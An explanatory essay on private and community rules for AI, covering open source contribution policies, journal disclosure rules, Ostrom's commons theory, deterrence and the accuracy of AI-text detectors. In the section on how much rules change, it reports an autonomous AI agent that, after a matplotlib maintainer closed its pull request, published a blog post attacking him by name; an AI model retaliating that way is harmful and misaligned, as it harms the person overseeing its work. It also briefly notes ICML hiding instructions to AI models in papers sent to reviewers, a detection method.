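# Private and community rulemaking for AI: who makes the rules, how they are enforced, and how they interact with state law

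## Private and community rules for AI, and who makes them

Private rules for artificial intelligence (AI) govern how people build or use AI, and are made and enforced by bodies other than the state. Volunteers who run open source software projects write such rules, as do companies that own AI models and online platforms, professional bodies, scientific journals and conferences, and insurers. The rules settle many everyday questions that few statutes are detailed enough to cover, such as whether a programmer may submit code that a model wrote, or whether the author of a paper has to name the tool that helped draft it.

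In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, the legal scholar Urs Gasser describes a field whose norms range from ethical principles to hard law and whose rule-makers include professional associations as well as lawmakers. He treats it as a case of polycentric governance, in which several independent decision-making centres have overlapping powers and none has final authority over all the others. Much of the debate on AI safety still focuses on legislation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that this focus underrates contracts, which govern even the fine details of economic life.

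### What counts as a private rule

A law binds people within its territory, but a private rule binds only people who want something the rule maker controls, such as an account, a publication or insurance cover. The rule maker usually punishes violations by withholding that thing or taking it away.

Voluntary principles carry no penalty for a breach, whoever issues them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes a framework for managing AI risk, but it is a set of principles because companies are free to ignore it. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), a comparison of the AI policies of six open source organisations, describes a private rule made by volunteers who hold no public office. The volunteers run matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, which prohibits contributions from autonomous AI agents and enforces the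 prohibition with bans and reports to GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) omits voluntary industry commitments because their issuer "holds no governance mandate". That test is sensible for a survey of public instruments, but it would also exclude matplotlib's prohibition. The consequences of a breach are a better criterion for anyone who wants to know what changes conduct.

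A company's internal policy is harder to distinguish from a private rule, because an employer can punish staff who break it. But an internal policy binds people who work under the company's direction, while a private rule binds outsiders. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, includes a bank that requires human involvement in every AI system it runs, and a services company whose interviewee described the situation as "Wild West externally, internal policies emerging". Companies without an outside regulator had to invent their own governance. If the bank wrote its requirement into its supplier contracts, the requirement would become a private rule for those suppliers.

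### Five kinds of rule maker

Open source projects publish code that anyone may copy and change under a public licence, but the projects and the foundations that support them control which new code is accepted. Owners of models and platforms control access through terms of service, the contract that a company sets for everyone who uses its service. AI providers' terms usually include a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the models. Professional bodies in law, medicine and some branches of engineering control who may practise, and journals and conferences control what they publish. Insurers choose which risks to cover, at what price and on what conditions.

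Some of these bodies make rules as owners and others as communities. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how companies hold data, computing power and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as private goods and govern them through property and contract. The paper contrasts this with the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who documented irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities with defined boundaries had long governed under their own rules. An open source project comes fairly close to Ostrom's pattern, because the people who write its AI rule also review the code submitted under it. A model provider's customers rarely have any say in its usage policy.

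Large companies have tried to make their rules more legitimate by copying public institutions. Platforms write rules in quasi-legal language, employ professional decision-makers and offer appeals, sometimes to a court-like outside body. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that this is probably not enough, because better procedure does not connect the rules to an identifiable political community, and calls for binding public law on the companies' rulebooks. That argument concerns whether people should obey private rules, not whether they do, and an illegitimate rule may be very effective.

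### One programmer, five sets of rules

A programmer at a small consulting firm who wants to write a data analysis tool with an AI model opens an account with a provider and accepts its terms, including its usage policy. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from the position of a consumer in the EU. Users must accept the terms to get access and must follow them afterwards. The terms are legally binding, but earlier research has shown that people understand such documents poorly. The first private rules the programmer encounters are therefore ones she has agreed to but may never have read. If the provider finds that she has broken them, it can close her account.

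She then sends part of the tool to an open source project on GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change for the project to review. GitHub's terms govern her account, while the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, govern the code. They may have copied the rule of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. Only a human can certify this, and that person must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licence and take full responsibility for it.

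Projects insist on a human partly for legal reasons. Manita and Amari explain that contributor agreements and review customs assume an accountable person who can vouch for where code came from, and that an AI agent has no legal standing to give a warranty. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many projects, also covers compliance with an AI tool's terms of use in its guidance to contributors. A project could therefore refuse code because the programmer breached the AI provider's contract.

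Next she writes the tool up for the Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS), which permits generative AI but requires authors to disclose it. She must name the systems and versions, describe where and how they helped, and confirm that people reviewed the output and made the main design decisions. An incomplete or inaccurate disclosure can bring penalties ranging from desk rejection (refusal without full peer review) to a report to her institution. The editors also decide what is publishable. JOSS (2026) announced in January that it was narrowing its scope and applied the change to papers already in the queue, so some papers that had met the old criteria became ineligible.

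Finally she advises a client on how to use the tool. If she were a lawyer or a doctor, a professional body could discipline her for passing on a model's advice unchecked, and in a bad case could end her right to practise. Most programmers need no licence, so professional discipline matters little for her unless she holds an engineer's licence or a chartered title, and even then mainly if clients care about it. The firm's insurer has more influence. Before it renews the policy, it can ask how staff check code from AI models, raise the price, or add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover, so that the firm pays if the tool causes the client that kind of loss.

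Nobody is responsible for making these demands consistent, and they vary even within open source. Manita and Amari found that the Apache Software Foundation recommends a label on AI-generated code, that the OpenInfra foundation adopted the label and made it compulsory, and that the Linux Foundation's guidance has no disclosure requirement.

### Why private rules rest on the state

In 1998 the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg argued that governments were not the only source of rules for the information society. As Katyal (2022) recounts in *Lex Reformatica*, Reidenberg compared the design choices of computer networks, which also steer what people do, to the medieval law merchant, a set of trading norms that emerged independently of local sovereigns. The comparison fits AI in that a provider can build a rule into a model so that it refuses certain requests. But it would be misleading to infer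 that private rules can do without the state.

Radin and Wagner (1998) made that objection at the time in *The Myth of Private Ordering*, arguing that property and contract presuppose a sovereign authority that enforces them and sets their limits. The programmer's case supports their argument. The provider's terms and the insurance policy are contracts. An open source licence works because copyright law lets authors forbid copying and then permit it on conditions. GitHub can shut someone out because the law protects its control of its own servers. A professional body's power to stop someone practising usually comes from a statute. State courts back all of these arrangements, but they can also refuse to enforce them. Radin and Wagner name duress, fraud, unconscionability (terms too unfair for a court to enforce) and public policy as limits on contract.

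Their example was the internet's domain names. The researchers who ran the system in the 1980s gave out names first come, first served, and saw no need to think hard about ownership. This custom was enough while little was at stake. But registrations rose from 156,961 in October 1995 to more than two million by early 1998, and names became valuable. Speculators registered other companies' trademarks to sell them back, and the disputes led to legal action. In November 1998, after months of negotiation under a US government policy, a new non-profit corporation, ICANN, took over formal authority for registration.

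Open source licences are a more current example of private rules that depend on state law. The Linux kernel's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that the US Copyright Office lets people claim copyright only in their own contributions to a work that includes AI-generated material. The post concludes that if nobody records which kernel code came from models, nobody in the US will be able to enforce the GPL. That goes too far, because the large body of code that people wrote keeps its copyright. But the GPL cannot be enforced on passages that copyright does not protect, and the maintainers cannot change that by voting.

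Day-to-day enforcement rarely involves a court. A maintainer closes a pull request and the matter ends there. This is quick and cheap, but Radin and Wagner point out that a group that runs on custom alone guarantees no due process to the people it excludes. Private rules can also be stricter than the law. Manita and Amari judge that LLVM, a project that builds programming tools, sets a stricter standard of human oversight than the EU's AI Act, because its contributors must be able to answer questions about their work during review, whereas the Act requires only that people have the capacity to oversee high-risk systems. The comparison is loose, since reviewing code is very different from overseeing a high-risk system.

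### Rules on development and rules on use

Rules on AI development govern how people build a system, including what data they train it on, how they test it and when they release it, while rules on use govern what people do with an existing system. The EU's AI Act separates providers of AI systems from deployers along roughly the same line. Most private rules on AI, including every rule in the programmer's case, concern use. Private rule makers enforce their rules by withholding something, and the companies that build the leading models need little that a code project, a journal or a professional body could withhold. Those companies' decisions about their own training are internal policy, even when they affect many people.

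Some private rules do govern how AI is developed. A company that publishes a model's weights can license them on conditions that bind anyone who adapts the model. A website owner can forbid AI companies to collect its pages as training data, and an insurer can ask a developer for test results before agreeing to cover it. Contracts about use can also affect development. Pandit and colleagues found, as others had before them, that generative AI services use their customers' data for training by default, so by accepting the terms, the programmer may have let the company train a later model on her data.

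### How much the rules change

A private rule should be judged by how much it changes what people do, which its text alone cannot show. By the spring of 2026, for example, the Linux kernel required contributors who had used an advanced coding tool to name it in an "Assisted-by" tag, and the documentation warned that omitting the tag might impede acceptance of their work. On 2 July the developer Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement, in a message that Pinchart (2026) quoted on the kernel's mailing list. Layton wrote that not everyone followed the rule, that it amounted to free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody had made clear why the project wanted the information. He gave no count of missing tags, so the extent of the non-compliance is unknown.

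In October the Linux kernel maintainers decided to drop the AI tag requirement, as Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. According to the news report that LPAR quotes, they still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but prefer that this information go in the covering letter rather than the changelog. A human must still sign the patch and take responsibility for it.

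The ban at matplotlib had a clearer result. On 9 February 2026 an autonomous agent opened a pull request, and two days later the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it under the ban, which kept the code out. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name, which no rule about pull requests could prevent. The reach of a private rule depends on whether its maker can detect and penalize breaches, and on how easily people can take their work to another project, supplier, journal or insurer.

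## Polycentric governance theory

Polycentric governance theory began as an argument about American cities. Around 1960 a typical metropolitan area contained many cities, counties and special districts with overlapping powers, and reformers wanted to replace them with one government. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called that government "Gargantua" and warned that its residents might wait two or three years for a new pavement.

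They called the existing arrangement polycentric. Its centres were formally independent, and whether they also worked as a system was a question of fact. The centres worked as a system to the extent that they took account of each other when competing, made contracts, cooperated, or had some way to settle conflicts.

By that test, AI governance is partly a system. Gasser describes policymakers who borrow from one another through workshops, standards bodies and informal calls, and lobbyists who promote the same approach in several jurisdictions. Private rule makers also copy one another, as OpenInfra did with Apache's label, but they mostly lack a forum for resolving conflicts between their rules.

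The 1961 paper's main example of useful competition was the Lakewood Plan, which began in Los Angeles County in 1954. Newly incorporated cities bought services instead of producing them. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with support staff, at a set price. A city could buy this policing, contract with a neighbouring city, hire a private firm for work such as street sweeping, or do the job itself. The county had to become more responsive, and it changed how it ran its police, fire and library services.

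Competition of this kind suits only services whose effects stay within a city's borders. Pasadena could not control its own smog, and a town that taxed or regulated polluters would be at a disadvantage if its neighbours did not. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought such cases needed mechanisms that could impose a decision. In southern California, water suppliers that pumped from the same underground basins took their conflicts to the state courts, whose rulings became much of the region's water policy. The theory's founding text therefore gave the state a large role, and Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought nobody could say in advance whether one centre or many would do better.

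### Ostrom's eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, studied the idea through fieldwork. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in several American cities and found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across a range of measures. She then studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater, where it is hard to exclude people and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others.

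The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom answered that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules and no limit on who could use it. Many real commons had rules and limited who could use them, and some had lasted for centuries.

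She first looked for particular rules that worked everywhere. The case studies contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do, and none of them reliably went with success. She therefore looked for more general features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked, and arrived at eight:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
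2. The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to what they get.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Someone watches both the users and the state of the resource, and the watchers either are users or answer to them.
5. A first breach brings a small penalty, and penalties grow for people who keep breaking the rules.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
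7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, users organise their rules in layers, from the local level upwards.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2009) reviewed more than 100 studies of these principles, and about two-thirds supported them. Research in Nepal, which eventually covered 229 irrigation systems, found that those run by farmers grew more rice, shared water more equally and stayed in better repair than those run by the government. These studies compare existing communities, and those that manage to organise themselves may differ in other ways that also help them.

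Laboratory experiments come closer to showing cause. Ostrom and her colleagues gave groups of eight people tokens to invest, either at a fixed return or in a shared resource that paid less as more people used it. A group earned the most by putting 36 tokens in the shared resource, but theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64. Players who could neither talk nor identify each other put in even more. When the researchers let players talk face to face, most kept their promises, although nothing enforced those promises. Players who could fine each other without first agreeing on a system fined so often that they lost much of the gain. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return.

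An experiment in Colombian villages is a warning to anyone drafting a private rule. Researchers told people in five villages that a new regulation limited the time they could spend harvesting a forest, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection each round. These villagers harvested more than people in five other villages, who had no rule but could talk to each other.

### Reviewers' time as a commons

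*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) treats the limited time and expertise of an open source project's reviewers as a shared resource. A contributor can use an AI model to generate a plausible change with little effort and gain a busier profile, or perhaps a payment, while reviewers who know the code, often volunteers, have to spend time checking it. "Slop" is the common name for such output when it looks competent, takes little effort to make and arrives in bulk.

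Part of their evidence comes from *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), in which the same three researchers analysed 1,154 posts from 15 discussions on Reddit and Hacker News. In one post, a developer described a team with 30 pull requests a day and six reviewers. The researchers chose discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", and people who use it already have a complaint, so the posts convey well what the burden feels like but are poor evidence of how common it is.

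In January 2026 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports because unfounded AI-generated ones took up too much reviewer time. In October its maintainer Daniel Stenberg reported that the invented flaws had largely disappeared, but that accurate AI-assisted reports still came in large numbers and often ran to hundreds of lines. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people using the same tools reported the same bugs. Better models alone will therefore not solve the problem, because accurate reports also take time to review.

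The comparison with Hardin's pasture is inexact because nobody controlled access to the pasture, whereas a maintainer can close a pull request unread or shut the project to outsiders. But by excluding people, the project would lose good contributions that it wants, and finding those contributions takes time, which it is short of.

Some of Ostrom's principles still apply when contributors are anonymous strangers. Governments rarely challenge a project's right to make its own rules, although the platform that hosts it matters more in practice. In 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers limit the number of open pull requests from people without write access. Projects can also fit their rules to local conditions. Baltes and colleagues suggest that a correction to documentation should need only a short description, while a change to login code should need tests and a detailed explanation. Projects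 can monitor the state of the resource by tracking review times, rounds of review and later defects. Software foundations could add a layer of governance above individual projects by pooling these figures, if someone paid for the work.

The principle of clear boundaries fails because anyone with an account can usually ask for a review. Baltes and colleagues would draw the boundary around contributions instead of people. A form would ask contributors which AI tools they used, which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the result. A bug report would need a test case or proof of concept that reproduces the bug. These requirements would also return some of the burden to the contributor, as Ostrom's second principle requires. But a model can fill in a form and write a test, and the test may rely on the same mistaken assumption as the code. They therefore want the platform to run the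 new test on the code from before the fix, where the test should fail.

Monitoring users is harder still. Baltes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify whether contributors have disclosed all their AI use, since the logs that some tools keep miss code pasted from a chat window. They conclude that the evidence requirements should apply to every contribution, whatever its declared origin. This is a sensible workaround, but it means giving up on enforcing a rule that permits AI use and requires people to disclose it.

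Penalties that grow with each offence depend on the offender coming back. Under the proposal, maintainers would first return an incomplete contribution, then limit a repeat offender's open pull requests or withdraw the right to merge code. A regular contributor would care about these penalties, but a stranger has no right to merge anything and may try again under a new name. Every first warning also takes up a reviewer's time, and appeals to a senior maintainer have the same drawback. Shared rulemaking works for regulars too, but someone who appears once with a generated patch is unlikely to join the discussion and has little reason to feel bound by its result.

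The proposals are untested, and Baltes and colleagues ask projects that adopt them to measure review effort and defects before and after. Projects may protect reviewers better by removing the incentive to submit, as curl did, than by policing each submission.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies the eight principles to the resources that go into AI: data, computing power, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. Data can be overused even though copying a dataset leaves the original intact, because people have limited time to document, host and maintain it. This argument comes from Elinor Ostrom's later work on knowledge. The paper's examples include data cooperatives modelled on credit unions and BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model using a public grant of supercomputer time. Most of these institutions are only a few years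 old, so it is too early to know which will last. Free-riding threatens all of them, but the shortage of computing power is probably the more serious limit, because a community cannot govern machines it has no way to obtain.

### Ranchers and diamond traders

Legal scholars have found communities that keep order with little help from the courts. Robert Ellickson studied how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle. His *Order without Law* (1991) reports that they seldom used the relevant law and often misunderstood it. The legal rule on who paid for damage varied across the county, but local custom held the owner of the cattle responsible everywhere. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of favours and damage. They gossiped about anyone who fell too far behind, then made threats, and in a bad case might harm a straying animal.

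Lisa Bernstein described a more formal arrangement in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), a study of the diamond trade. New York dealers made valuable deals orally and took their disputes to arbitrators at their trade association, the Diamond Dealers Club. A dealer who ignored an award could lose membership, and diamond exchanges in other countries would hear about it. Because dealers trade largely on trust, the damage to the dealer's reputation could end their career.

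Both groups dealt with the same people for years, heard about misconduct quickly and could not leave without giving up a home or a livelihood. An anonymous contributor to an open source project has no such ties. Close ties kept insiders honest but also made it hard for outsiders to get in, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to copy the model. Both communities also relied on the state. The ranchers held their land under state law, and New York courts could enforce the club's awards, much as Radin and Wagner would expect.

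### Who answers for the rules

Ranchers and diamond traders made rules for themselves, but many private AI rules bind people who had no part in making them. Julia Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008) examines why people accept such rules. They may think the regulator serves their interests, think that what it does is right, or simply take it for granted. A regulator set up by statute can fall back on the law, but a private one has to win active support because it asks people to change their behaviour when they may have no legal duty to do so.

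Her example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Consumers support the scheme because they approve of its aims, and suppliers accept it largely because consumers care. Similarly, many authors probably accept a journal's AI disclosure rule because they want to publish.

A regulator may need support from groups that want incompatible things. A board of experts, for example, will satisfy those who value competence but annoy those who want representation. ICANN, the body that took over internet domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures to meet such demands. Black cites Jonathan Koppell's conclusion that no group ended up seeing it as very legitimate.

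Responsibility is also hard to place when one body writes a rule, another looks for breaches and a third punishes them, which Black calls the problem of "many hands". The rule's writer is hard to blame for poor enforcement, and so is the enforcer for a bad rule. If the Journal of Open Source Software reports an author to a university for an inaccurate AI disclosure, the university decides what happens next, even though the journal made the rule, and the author may have to argue with both. Black leaves open whether each body should answer for the whole arrangement or only for its own part.

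### One centre or many

Supporters of polycentric governance point out that many centres can try different rules at once. Open source projects already differ widely in their AI rules, and a mistake by one of them does limited harm. But people learn little from these experiments unless someone compares the results, and few projects publish the data needed to do so. Local knowledge is a stronger argument, because a project's maintainers know which parts of their code are dangerous to change, and no legislator could write that down for every project.

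Having many centres may also make it harder for an industry to capture regulators, or bend them to its own interests. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, accept that a single global institution for AI would give lobbyists a single target, but add that powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum, while smaller ones cannot. Rulemakers in AI can also depend on the few companies that own the leading models and main platforms. A project on GitHub, for example, is formally independent but can use only the controls that GitHub gives it. It could move to another host, at the risk of losing contributors.

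Their paper sets out the trade-offs clearly, though it concerns organisations of states and so applies to private rules only by analogy. A single strong institution can influence rules outside its own field. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so powerful that the drafters of environmental treaties avoided measures that might conflict with trade rules. A single institution also saves poorer countries and civil society groups the cost of following many forums.

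However, central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. A central body that demands strict commitments may lose members, and one that fails can discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. For now, they recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps.

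Contradictory rules can do damage. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of the chemicals it restricted. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and the parties took almost three decades to agree on an amendment. Defenders of polycentric governance reply that separate bodies often coordinate without anyone in charge, and that scattered trade agreements eventually grew into the WTO. Cihon and colleagues note that this took decades, which makes it a poor model for AI.

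A further objection is forum shopping, in which people choose whichever rule maker suits them best. The United States led most of the successful cases. Developed countries, for example, moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker parties can also gain, as campaigners against landmines did when they won a ban by taking the issue to a new forum. The private equivalent is exit, which means taking one's work outside a rule's reach. An author can use exit to avoid an unreasonable rule or a good one. Proposals for regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete for the firms they oversee, depend on exit from unreasonable rules outweighing exit from good ones.

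Gaps are harder to deal with, because there may be no centre responsible for a given harm, such as the AI agent's blog post about matplotlib's maintainer. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren would send such cases to a court or a higher level of government, though they warned that each appeal upwards tends to centralise power.

Most of these rule makers have no democratic mandate. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should use the standards of democracy and justice to judge both how global AI rules are made and what they do. They describe a strongly decentralised field in which no global institution has taken the central role. A Council of Europe inventory lists 154 AI initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021.

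Under Black's analysis, people can accept a rule maker for its competence or fairness. Ostrom's third principle also gives those affected by rules a voice in making them. Regular contributors to an open source project have that voice, but a model provider's customers do not. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* treats this principle as the sharpest difference between a commons and a firm, where the owners set the rules.

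### When private rules should hold

The theory predicts that a private rule will hold where the people it binds know each other, expect to keep dealing with each other, can see whether others comply, and would lose a lot by leaving. Ostrom counted easy exit among the conditions that help people cooperate, because those who keep their word can walk away from those who do not. But penalties are more effective when leaving means a large loss, and that loss also traps people under bad rules.

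In AI projects, therefore, the same rule may work on regular contributors but fail on people who take part only briefly. A model provider's customers are mostly strangers to each other, so the provider's rules have to depend on what it can detect and on its power to close accounts.

The Linux kernel community is a partial test of the theory. Many developers have worked together for years and have much to lose if maintainers stop trusting them. But a reviewer often cannot tell whether a model helped to write a patch, which may be one reason the compulsory AI tag did not last. The rule that a person must sign each patch remained, and a reviewer can easily see whether a patch is signed.

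## How to test whether a private rule changes conduct

Anyone who has to draft a private rule, or judge one, can test it with five questions, asked in this order:

1. Whom does the rule bind, and what would exit cost them?
2. Can anyone see a breach?
3. What sanction follows, and how often?
4. Can the accused appeal?
5. Did conduct change compared with what would have happened anyway?

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's degree in public policy. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly AI-written. Applicants had a lot to lose, since anyone who wanted this degree had to apply on its terms. But the admissions office did not screen essays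 with detection software and had no system for penalising violations, so the rule relied almost entirely on applicants' honesty.

### The deterrence formula

A rule deters a person when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the cost of the sanction, exceeds the gain from the breach:

chance × sanction > gain

In a simple version of the economic theory of crime that Gary Becker published in 1968, a rule deters people when the expected loss from a sanction is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose an author can save 10 hours by letting a model write a paper against a journal's rule, and would lose 400 hours of work if caught. The rule deters the author if the chance of being caught is above 10/400, or 2.5 percent. If the author would lose only 20 hours, the chance has to be above 50 percent.

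The chance that matters is the chance of being caught and punished. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a series of probabilities multiplied together: arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentence. Private rules work the same way. If reviewers notice one breach in five, editors investigate half of those, and a quarter of the investigations end in a sanction, the overall chance of a sanction is 2.5 percent. At that rate, the author in the example would have nothing to lose on average by breaking the rule.

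The easier a sanction is to escape, the less it deters. If a platform closes an account and the user can open another in ten minutes, the user loses ten minutes, so even certain detection will not deter a breach that saves an hour.

False accusations weaken deterrence too, because people who may be punished anyway have less reason to comply. Deterrence depends on the difference between a rule-breaker's chance of punishment and an innocent person's. If the journal punishes 5 percent of rule-breakers and 3 percent of innocent authors, breaking the rule adds only two percentage points of risk. Two percent of 400 hours is 8 hours, less than the 10 hours saved by breaking the rule.

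A rule maker can also reduce the gain, as curl did when it stopped paying for security reports.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the sanction. The criminologist Nagin concludes that in practice the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the sanction. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and total crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 percent. By contrast, a study in Florida looked for a drop in offending at 18, when young people move to adult courts and face much heavier penalties, and found almost none.

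The sanction still has to be unpleasant enough to deter people. In another randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. But beyond a certain point, extra severity seems to add little. Nagin attributes this to the other consequences of being caught, such as the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social standing. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, adds that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

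*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reports that deterrence usually has a weak effect, and that people respond to the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. When police publicised a crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell, then returned to their old level as drivers realised that the risk was still low. Tyler cites an estimate that a risk below about 30 percent has little or no effect on behaviour. If that holds for private rules, the 2.5 percent in the example is far too low, and a journal cannot make up for rare detection with a harsh ban. Authors may be more cautious than the people in these studies because they have reputations to protect, but a drafter should treat the formula's answer as a minimum.

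The admissions case shows how much the perception of a penalty matters. Isley and colleagues estimate that in 2023 and 2024 each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics. In a separate experiment, admissions staff recognised AI writing better than chance and gave lower marks to essays they suspected. There was probably a penalty, but nobody had announced it, and the use of AI kept rising.

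Evidence on the speed of punishment is weaker. Tyler ranks it between certainty and severity. Project HOPE, a court program that began in Hawaii, punished probation violations with immediate but short jail terms. Many other programs copied it, but *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* notes that a 2016 field experiment at four sites produced negative results.

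### What a flag proves

Most rule makers look for breaches with some imperfect test, such as a reviewer's suspicion or a piece of software. A detector makes two kinds of error: it misses some breaches, and it flags some innocent people. How far to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, which is the share of people who break the rule in the first place. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent cases, and a rule maker uses it on 1,000 people:

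| | 200 people break the rule | 20 people break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Innocent people flagged | 16 | 19.6 on average |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 48% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of breaches that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent cases that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of human texts and 95 percent of AI texts. Its flags are correct 95 percent of the time when half of all essays come from AI, but only about 16 percent of the time when 1 percent do.

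As a rule reduces breaches, a larger share of flags will be wrong. If a journal cut breaches from 20 percent to 2 percent, about half its flags would now be wrong, and it would need more evidence before punishing anyone.

A detector's score does not solve this problem. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" may be the software's confidence score, or an estimate of how many sentences look AI-written, rather than the probability that AI wrote the text. Even a true probability would depend on an assumed base rate of AI-written text, which may not match the group being tested.

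One practical response is for the institution to first set the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call this limit a "policy cap". It determines the score above which the detector flags a text. A lower cap lets more breaches through. The cap limits only the share of innocent people flagged, so a large institution with a strict cap can still accuse many people wrongly.

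### How accurate AI-text detectors are

No detector can be perfect if people and AI models sometimes write the same thing. Schnell puts the lowest possible average error at half the overlap between human and AI texts when the two are equally common. If the overlap is 10 percent, even an ideal detector will be wrong 5 percent of the time. Nobody knows the true overlap, which varies with the kind of writing and the model.

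According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detector company Pangram reports 99.98 percent accuracy on AI-generated text, and its competitor GPTZero reports an average of 99.76 percent with 0.08 percent false positives. Independent tests support these claims for simple cases. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words written by people before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99 percent of passages that AI models wrote from a basic prompt.

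The detectors did worse when Epoch AI showed a model five passages by an author and told it to imitate the author's style. They missed between 10 and 18 percent of the AI passages, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. Zero false positives in 495 passages is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent. At 0.6 percent, a detector would wrongly flag about 450 human-written reviews among the more than 75,000 that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, received in 2025.

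Rules that permit some AI use are harder to enforce. Many conferences let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took reviews written before AI models could have helped and had models polish them or write new ones. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero identified 98.3 and 95.8 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews, but also labelled 3.1 and 3.4 percent of the permitted, polished ones as "AI". That error rate is far too high for automatic punishment. Still, the paper's title goes a little too far, because a conference could use flags as a reason to look more closely and could gather other evidence. The machine learning conference ICML gathered such evidence in 2026 by hiding instructions to AI models in the papers it sent to reviewers.

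#### Errors against non-native writers

Schnell recounts the best-known evidence of bias, a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them. Several early detectors relied on how predictable the words were, and people writing in a second language often use a narrower, more predictable vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6 percent, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors.

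Later results are more mixed. Another team built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test and found no evidence of bias against non-native writers. Isley and colleagues used GPTZero and found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or people who had taken a language test. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that the detector company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper also raises the possibility of bias against autistic writers, but the evidence for that is so far anecdotal.

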